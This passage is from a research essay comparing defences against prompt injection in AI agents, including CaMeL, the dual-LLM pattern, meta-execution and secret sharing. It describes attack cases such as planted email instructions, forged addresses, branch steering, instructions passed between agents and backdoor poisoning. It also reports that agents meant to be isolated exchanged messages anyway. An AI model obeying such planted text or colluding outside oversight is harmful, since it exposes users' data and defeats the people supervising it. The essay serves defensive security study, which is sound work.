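The proposal then largely dropped out of discussion. A commenter on Christiano's 2016 proposal searched the forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" and found only one passing reference to either in the previous three years. They asked whether researchers no longer thought the problem important, had run out of ideas for solving it, or were too few to work on every alignment problem. One person who replied compared such approaches to building a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents, and doubted that the bureaucracy would necessarily behave well.

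## CaMeL: a planner that never reads untrusted text

A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker plants in text that an AI agent reads while doing a task. For example, an attacker might send someone an email that tells their AI assistant to forward all their messages to a stranger. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the email and may obey it. The user's request and the email reach the language model as a single stream of tokens, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow the instructions in one part of the stream and treat the rest only as data.

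Willison argues that catching 99% of planted instructions with a filter doesn't solve the problem, because attackers will look for the 1% that get through. For the same reason, Christiano measured security by how hard it is to find an attack. But meta-execution tries to keep every copy from reading a whole hostile message, whereas Willison's approach lets one model read all of it and doesn't let that model act.

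### The dual-model pattern

Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) divides an assistant into two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The *privileged* model takes the user's requests and can use tools, for example to send emails. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Designers should expect it to start acting against the user's interests at any moment.

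Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model outputs a command to fetch the email, and the controller runs it and stores the text as $VAR1. The next command is to summarize $VAR1, so the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then outputs a command to show $VAR2 to the user. It receives only the names of the two variables, not their contents, so nothing in the email can influence it.

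Willison allowed one exception, when the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a few fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on. Christiano's low-bandwidth overseer works under a similar restriction.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the design. An attacker can also target the user. For example, a planted instruction could make the quarantined model write a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into a hostile website.

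### Sending Bob a document

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes another weakness. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to find the address in them. If an attacker has added a false address for Bob, the assistant carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

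The paper's own system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models and adds an interpreter that tracks data. The privileged model becomes a planner that writes a complete program, and the quarantined model becomes a reader that the program can call.

1. The planner sees the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
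2. The interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the extraction step, it gives the notes to the reading model, which must return an email address. The reading model can return the wrong address, but not a paragraph of instructions.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Bob's address came from the notes, so it carries their tag.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a short Python function that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, and then allows or refuses the action.

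Suppose the policy allows the assistant to send a document only to people who already have permission to read it. If the reading model returns the attacker's address, the interpreter refuses to send the document or asks the user to approve it. It does the same with Bob's real address if Bob doesn't have permission yet. But if the notes give the address of a colleague who has permission to read the document but never asked for it, the interpreter sends it to that colleague, because the policy checks whether the recipient has permission, not whether the address is Bob's.

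### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is that untrusted text can't change the program the planner wrote. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this *control-flow integrity*. The text can influence which branches the interpreter takes, but it can't add a step. The guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is, because the planner never reads it.

CaMeL also guarantees that values can't go where the policy forbids, but only if the interpreter tracks every value correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found several faults in this tracking. For example, inserting an untrusted value into text could make the value count as trusted.

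The interpreter can also miss dependencies when the program skips a step. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never records that "rich" depends on the balance. A later step that emails an outsider only if "rich" is true can then run, and the email reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't insert these lines, but the planner might write something similar by accident.

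When a program fails, CaMeL's planner can try again, and the error message may depend on private or untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages, but Garby and colleagues note that this provides no formal guarantee. They designed a programming language for agents and used proof-checking software to prove that programs written in it don't leak data in these ways.

### What an attacker can still do

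An attacker can still deceive the reading model. If a user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, a planted review can make the summary false. The program runs as written, and showing the summary to the user breaks no policy.

The guarantee that untrusted text can't change the program is also less useful when the program follows instructions in that text. In one test by Garby and colleagues, the user asked an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner couldn't see the file, so it wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools. The attacker's text didn't change this program, but it could determine what the program did. The attack succeeded when the researchers ran CaMeL without policies.

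Policies are difficult to write correctly, and someone has to keep them up to date. Under a strict policy, the system often asks the user for approval. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that users may tire of these requests and start approving everything. They wrote that prompt injection was "not fully solved".

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. For *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code to run on all 97 tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two language models, three times each, with and without policies. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and how many tasks the agents completed without an attack.

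| Test | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (Ma and Schmid) | none, with GPT-4o mini | 31.5% | 70.1% |
| All tasks (Ma and Schmid) | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | CaMeL without policies | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | CaMeL with policies | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 (Garby and colleagues) | CaMeL without policies | 4 of 382 | 70.8% |
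| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 (Garby and colleagues) | CaMeL with policies | 0 of 357 | 37.5% |

Both teams were comparing CaMeL with their own systems, and the table leaves out attacked banking runs that didn't finish. Even so, in both studies CaMeL stopped almost all of these attacks, and an agent with its full protection failed most of its tasks.

The banking results also show that most of CaMeL's protection comes from separating the planner from the reading model. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a task and an attack, the attack needs a tool that a program for the user's task would not normally contain. For example, a program that summarises recent payments does not need to send money. The separation is usually enough to stop these attacks. In the other 47 combinations, the program already contains what the attacker needs, so the policies matter more. Even there, only 3 of 282 attacks succeeded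 without policies, so the policies seem to add little protection for something that almost halves the number of completed tasks. But AgentDojo is older than CaMeL, and an attacker who knew how CaMeL worked would plant a false address or account number instead of an instruction.

Both teams' own systems complete more tasks by relaxing CaMeL's restrictions. Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw lets the planner read extracts from untrusted text after an ordinary program has shortened them and replaced details such as email addresses and account numbers. It completed 60.8% of the tasks, and 4 of the 629 attacks succeeded. Garby and colleagues' agent lets the planner approve some uses of untrusted data in advance, such as paying the account named in a bill. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, and 2 of 432 attacks succeeded.

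In both successes, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Garby and colleagues report that the same case was one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation, though CaMeL's designers considered it outside the system's scope. (In the other, the agent had only quoted hotel reviews word for word.) Blocking every payment based on the file stops the attack, but it also prevents the agent from paying a real bill. A tag records that an account number came from the file, whether the number is real or forged. Prio's servers have a similar limitation, since they can check a report's form but not its truth.

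### Plans that have to change

CaMeL's planner has to write the program before the data is read. This suits AgentDojo, where only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces 60 tasks that all require such changes and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's checkout page telling the agent to log in first. An agent that ignores all third-party instructions can't be hijacked by them, but it also can't follow the helpful ones. CaMeL completed far fewer of the 60 tasks than an undefended agent.

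Agents that operate a computer through its screen have the same difficulty, because they normally look at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program that covers every situation it can foresee. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The agents retained up to 57% of the performance that leading models reach without the defence.

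More branches also give an attacker more options. Foerster and colleagues described *branch steering*, in which misleading images or text on the screen make the reading model report something false, and showed that this can send the program down a branch the attacker wants. Policies for computer-use agents are hard to write because a click can log in, delete a file or open a hostile website, depending on what is under the pointer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes checking the requests that the agent's actions send to websites and other services, but leaves open how to check the meaning of free-form content.

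Writing the whole program in advance also lets a system check it before it uses any tool, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only on reaching that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT checks every path through the program before it runs and shows the planner any path that breaks the rule, so the planner can add the missing step. It can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as a requirement to resolve every open incident before finishing. Because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

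### Agents that instruct other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. In their test, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary, including this instruction, into its message to a third agent, which handled emails and chat messages. The third agent's planner treated the message as a trusted request and wrote a program that also emailed the applications to the outside address.

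Their solution is a message format that splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of named values, which it doesn't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on data from a tool. In tests with five language models on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average without a defence and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. None succeeded with the new message format. The tests ran without policies, so they measured only the effect of separating planning from reading.

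One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune, because attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in large tests. The defence reduced task completion less for stronger models. On a separate set of industrial tasks without attacks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The new message format lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models.

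### How this differs from secret sharing

CaMeL protects the user through *separation by authority*, in which the model that reads the hostile text sees all of it but has no authority to act. Secret sharing instead hides the data from the parties that hold it.

Secret sharing fails when too many parties pool their shares. CaMeL's guarantees are meant to hold even if an attacker controls everything the reading model writes, but they fail if that text reaches a planner as an instruction, as it did in the test with job applications. CaMeL also depends on a single uncorrupted interpreter, whereas MPC avoids relying on any one party.

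Separating components by authority can work even when they are identical. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same language model for planning and reading. A message that misleads one copy would probably mislead the other, but only the copy without tools receives it.

CaMeL provides some privacy as a side effect. The planner never receives the meeting notes, so the company that runs it doesn't see them. Willison points out that the reading model can be smaller and might run on the user's own computer. Whoever runs the reading model can still read the notes in full.

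An optional version of SecureClaw combines the two kinds of separation. Two servers use MPC to check an agent's proposed action against the policy, so that neither server sees the details of the action. This assumes that the servers are semi-honest and don't collude. The MPC check doesn't make the agent any harder to deceive, and a malicious server could cause the system to approve an action that the policy forbids.

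## One hostile sentence under four ways of splitting

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether Ann is free tonight, and Ann's message reads "I am not playing solitaire tonight." The assistant runs on Christiano's imagined agent, which fails whenever it reads "not playing solitaire". Suppose it fails by outputting a command to send the user's files to a stranger. The assistant's designers don't know about the phrase, so they can't delete it from messages. They can divide the message, or the work of reading it, in four ways.

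### What each component sees

**Additive shares.** Two servers run the agent on shares of the message. If the user's computer shares each letter as in the example with n, "not" might become "veq" on one server and "wjc" on the other. The server with "veq" can't tell whether the word is "not" or "but", because the other server could hold "kpc" instead. The phrase doesn't change what either server does. But together they compute the agent's output, so the user's computer recovers the command to send the files.

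**Token positions.** Several servers run the agent on ordinary numbers, and each handles only some of the positions in the message, as in Cascade. The server that handles "solitaire" holds a hidden state that also depends on the earlier words, as Thomas and colleagues explain, so its piece is not independent of "not playing". *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much a single state can reveal when the user's device runs the first layers of a model and a remote server runs later ones. A small neural network that looked at one position at a time recovered about 59% of the tokens when the device ran two layers, and about 35% when it ran eight. These figures are rough because the test used only 221 tokens. An attacker who also used the neighbouring positions could probably do better. As with additive shares, the servers only do arithmetic,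 and they compute the same harmful command.

**Questions about meaning.** Copies of the agent work on the message by meta-execution, and each can use what it knows about its own piece. No copy reads the whole phrase unless one of them puts it back together.

**A reader without authority.** The reader sees the whole message and follows the hostile sentence, but it has no tools. In a system like CaMeL, the interpreter accepts only "yes" or "no" from the reader, so it rejects the command to send the files. The reader can still return the wrong answer, so an assistant asked to book a table if Ann is free might book one for an evening when she is busy.

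| Way of splitting | What a component sees | Can the phrase affect it? | Can it use judgement? | Does the whole system still fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive shares | Random numbers | No | No | Yes |
| Token positions | Hidden states that depend on earlier words | Not while it only does arithmetic | No | Yes |
| Questions about meaning | A word or a description of part of the sentence | Only if the phrase reappears | Yes, about its piece | Perhaps not on this phrase, but there is no proof |
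| Reader without authority | The reader sees everything, the planner nothing | The reader yes, the planner no | The reader about the message, the planner about the request | It may give a wrong answer, but it can't add a step |

### Why a share can neither mislead nor inform

The results for additive shares follow from the definition of secret sharing.

1. A share has the same probability distribution whatever the message is.
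2. What its holder does depends only on the share, the holder's instructions and any random choices it makes.
3. The probability of each thing the holder might do is therefore the same for every message. No wording can make it more likely to misbehave.
4. For the same reason, no wording can make it more likely to do something useful. If the holder raises an alarm on 1% of harmless messages, it raises an alarm on 1% of hostile ones.
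5. A correct protocol returns what the original function would have returned. If the agent fails on the message, so does the joint computation.

The argument also covers the messages a server receives during the protocol, as long as no more than t parties pool what they know. In protocols that rely on a computational assumption, the probabilities are only nearly equal, and only for holders with realistic computing power. The argument doesn't cover anyone who sees the output. In private inference that is the user, who can read whatever the agent wrote.

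A piece can also depend on the message only slightly. Suppose switching from one message to another changes the probability of any set of possible pieces by at most 0.05. The probability of any action by the component then changes by no more than that. A hostile message can raise the component's chance of misbehaving by at most five percentage points compared with a harmless one, and a component that raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless messages can detect at most 6% of hostile ones.

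The same limit applies to harm and detection, but a piece may allow one without the other. A copy that sees only the word "solitaire" can tell that the message mentions a card game, and the word alone doesn't trigger the failure. Meta-execution relies on finding enough pieces like this. A component can therefore make judgements without being vulnerable, but the proof from independence then doesn't apply.

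Any replacement for that proof has to rely on facts about the agent, for example, that "solitaire" alone doesn't make it fail. The proof for shares needs no such facts, so it holds for every phrase and every agent, including agents whose weaknesses nobody has discovered.

### Computing a safer function

One objection is that the servers could compute a safer function instead of the agent's original output. If the designers knew the phrase, for example, the servers could remove it without reading the message. For each stretch of 21 characters, they would compute a hidden 1 if it matched the phrase and a hidden 0 if it didn't. They would then multiply the characters by 1 minus that number, which would blank out any match. The agent would receive a harmless message, and neither server would know whether the phrase had been there.

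This works, but the same filter would work just as well on one machine that could read the message. Splitting the message into shares doesn't help the designers find the phrase either.

Some safer functions work even when nobody knows what the attack is. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) studied data owners who train a model together by sending shares of their data to a few servers. In tests with 20 owners, one owner with poisoned data could plant a backdoor that worked every time. The servers had followed the protocol correctly, but some of the data they trained the model on was poisoned.

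In SafeNet, each owner instead trains a separate model and splits it into shares. The servers work only on these shares, so they never read the models. They discard models that do badly on test data from all the owners, then take a majority vote of the rest. Chaudhari and colleagues tested the system with up to nine of the 20 owners compromised and found that it greatly reduced the success of backdoor attacks. Nine corrupted models can't outvote eleven honest ones that agree, though a mistake by one honest model would produce a tie. Training can also be much faster, because the owners do it without cryptography. For one neural network, it was 39 times as fast as with an existing four-server protocol.

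The protection against poisoning comes from the vote, and it would be the same if a trusted person collected the 20 models and counted the votes. Chaudhari and colleagues' definition of security separately requires that the protocol match the imagined trusted party and that the trained model withstand poisoned data. The ordinary training protocols met the first requirement but failed the second.

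MPC can still help indirectly, because its secrecy can make a safer function possible. Hospitals that would never show one another their models might agree to a vote if it is computed on secret shares. But someone has to design that function, and nobody knows one for language models that reliably ignores every hostile message.

### Making an attack harder to find

A defender of meta-execution could reply that it doesn't need a proof of independence if it makes attacks much harder to find, which was Christiano's aim. Suppose a copy summarises Ann's message by choosing at random among ten equally good wordings for each of the three words in the phrase. It then writes the exact phrase in one of every 1,000 summaries on average. An attacker who previously needed one message to cause a failure now has a 63% chance of causing at least one with 1,000 messages.

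That is a real improvement, especially if each attempt costs money or might expose the attacker, but its size depends on the phrase. If only one of the three words has alternatives, as might happen when the phrase contains a name or a technical term, ten messages give the attacker a 65% chance. The calculation also assumes that the copies choose evenly among the alternatives. A language model may strongly prefer one wording, and an attacker with the same model could find out which.

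Secret sharing behaves differently under repeated attempts. However many messages the attacker sends, a server's shares reveal nothing and influence nothing, but the joint computation fails on the first message.

Much of cryptography, including Feldman's method of checking shares, also relies on attacks requiring a lot of computation. But cryptographers have tried for decades to find faster attacks, and they can say how the computation required grows as the numbers get longer. Nobody can make a similar estimate of how hard it is to find messages that mislead a language model. Christiano expected that even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it had made a system more secure.

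Division can also work against the defender, because splitting up a harmful request may hide it from a component that would have refused it.

### Components with a common weakness

Secret-sharing thresholds are based on the number of separate break-ins, but one hostile message can compromise every component that reads it. How much a majority vote still helps depends on how many weaknesses the components share.

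Suppose a message picked at random misleads each of five components with probability 0.1, and the system follows the majority. If the components fail independently, the probability that at least three of them fail is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.9%. If all five have the same weakness, they fail together, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time. The table adds a case in between, where 5% of messages mislead every component and the remaining failures are independent. Each component still fails 10% of the time.

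| Number of components | Independent weaknesses | Partly shared weaknesses | One common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 5.0% | 10% |

With partly shared weaknesses, adding components can never bring the failure rate below 5%.

These figures are for random messages, but an attacker can search for one that works. If the five components have independent weaknesses, about one message in 117 misleads a majority, so an attacker who can test messages in advance needs about 117 attempts on average, compared with ten for a single component. With 21 independent components, the average rises to about 740,000. If all the components share the same weakness, it stays at ten however many there are.

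Models from different companies make strongly correlated errors, so combining them does not ensure independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

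The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even after the researchers controlled for whether the models came from the same company. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but provide less of a check on one another. Kim and colleagues also found that when one model marks another's answers, it tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given too. A component that reviews the work of others could likewise miss errors it would have made itself.

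A vote doesn't necessarily help in these conditions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't reveal which one. Weak models in the group may partly explain the vote's poor result.

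The pattern also appears outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would be perfect correlation. Earlier research on people found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Surprising events could explain some of the correlation, since they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

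None of these studies tested hostile messages, so they don't show how often an attack on one model works on another. But they give no reason to assume that models fail independently. Strings of text that researchers developed on open models misled GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is direct evidence against independence.

SafeNet shows when a threshold can apply to harmful data. An owner with poisoned data can corrupt only its own model, because no other owner trains on that data. To corrupt ten models, an attacker has to compromise ten owners. An assistant could use the same principle to check a fact by having five components read five unrelated websites. An attacker who controls one site can then directly mislead only one component. If all five read the same page, an attacker who controls that page can mislead all of them. Even with separate sites, an attacker may be able to plant the same text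 on several of them, for example by posting reviews.

### Keeping AI agents apart

Secret sharing also assumes that the parties holding shares won't collude, which is harder to justify for AI agents than for rival companies. MORSE relied on each cloud provider having something to gain from exposing the other. Copies of one model working for the same operator have no such rivalry and may all benefit from pooling what they know if their aims are similar. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

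The damage from an unplanned message depends on how the designers split the input. With two additive shares, one message is enough to expose the whole secret. In meta-execution, a copy that quotes its piece to another copy may help reassemble the dangerous phrase. In a system like CaMeL, a single channel for free text from the reader to the planner is enough to expose the planner to hostile text.

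Unlike the other methods, secret sharing prevents the hidden message from causing collusion, because its wording has no effect on what the holders of the shares do. If they pool their shares, they do so for another reason, such as their training or other instructions. Readable text can include an instruction to pass it on, so an attacker may be able to break the separation with the same message that the separation was meant to contain.

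The operator therefore has to enforce the separation from outside, by controlling which channels the agents can use. This is easier when each component needs to send only a few kinds of message. A program can check that a reader has returned "yes" or "no", but it can't easily check whether a paragraph contains something another agent shouldn't see.

### What shares do prevent

Hiding content from servers protects against targeted sabotage. Suppose a criminal takes over a server and wants to change the answers to questions about one company. If the server can read prompts, the criminal can change only those answers and leave the rest correct. Tests that never mention the company won't reveal the problem.

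A server that holds only shares can't tell which questions are about the company. Jagielski and colleagues note that it has to choose its changes without knowing the hidden values. It can add 1 to its share of every letter, but it can't change only the letters that are n. To affect questions about the company, it has to tamper with all prompts or a random selection. If it spoils 1% of answers at random, it misses 99% of the questions about the company. A user who sends 300 test questions with known answers then has a 95% chance of noticing at least one wrong answer. SPDZ's tags would catch the tampering much more reliably, but even without them the server can't target particular questions.

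This protection covers only what the shares hide. A server may still see who sent a prompt, when they sent it and roughly how long it is, and could use these details to choose a victim. The simulated attacks on semi-honest protocols also showed that choosing changes blindly during training limits an attacker less than one might expect.

Shares also don't protect against a backdoor already in the model. If someone has trained the model to give false answers whenever a prompt names the company, the servers compute those false answers on shares, as they would any others. The backdoor still targets prompts by their content, even though no server can read them. Looking for such a backdoor means examining the model, which doesn't require access to anyone's prompts.
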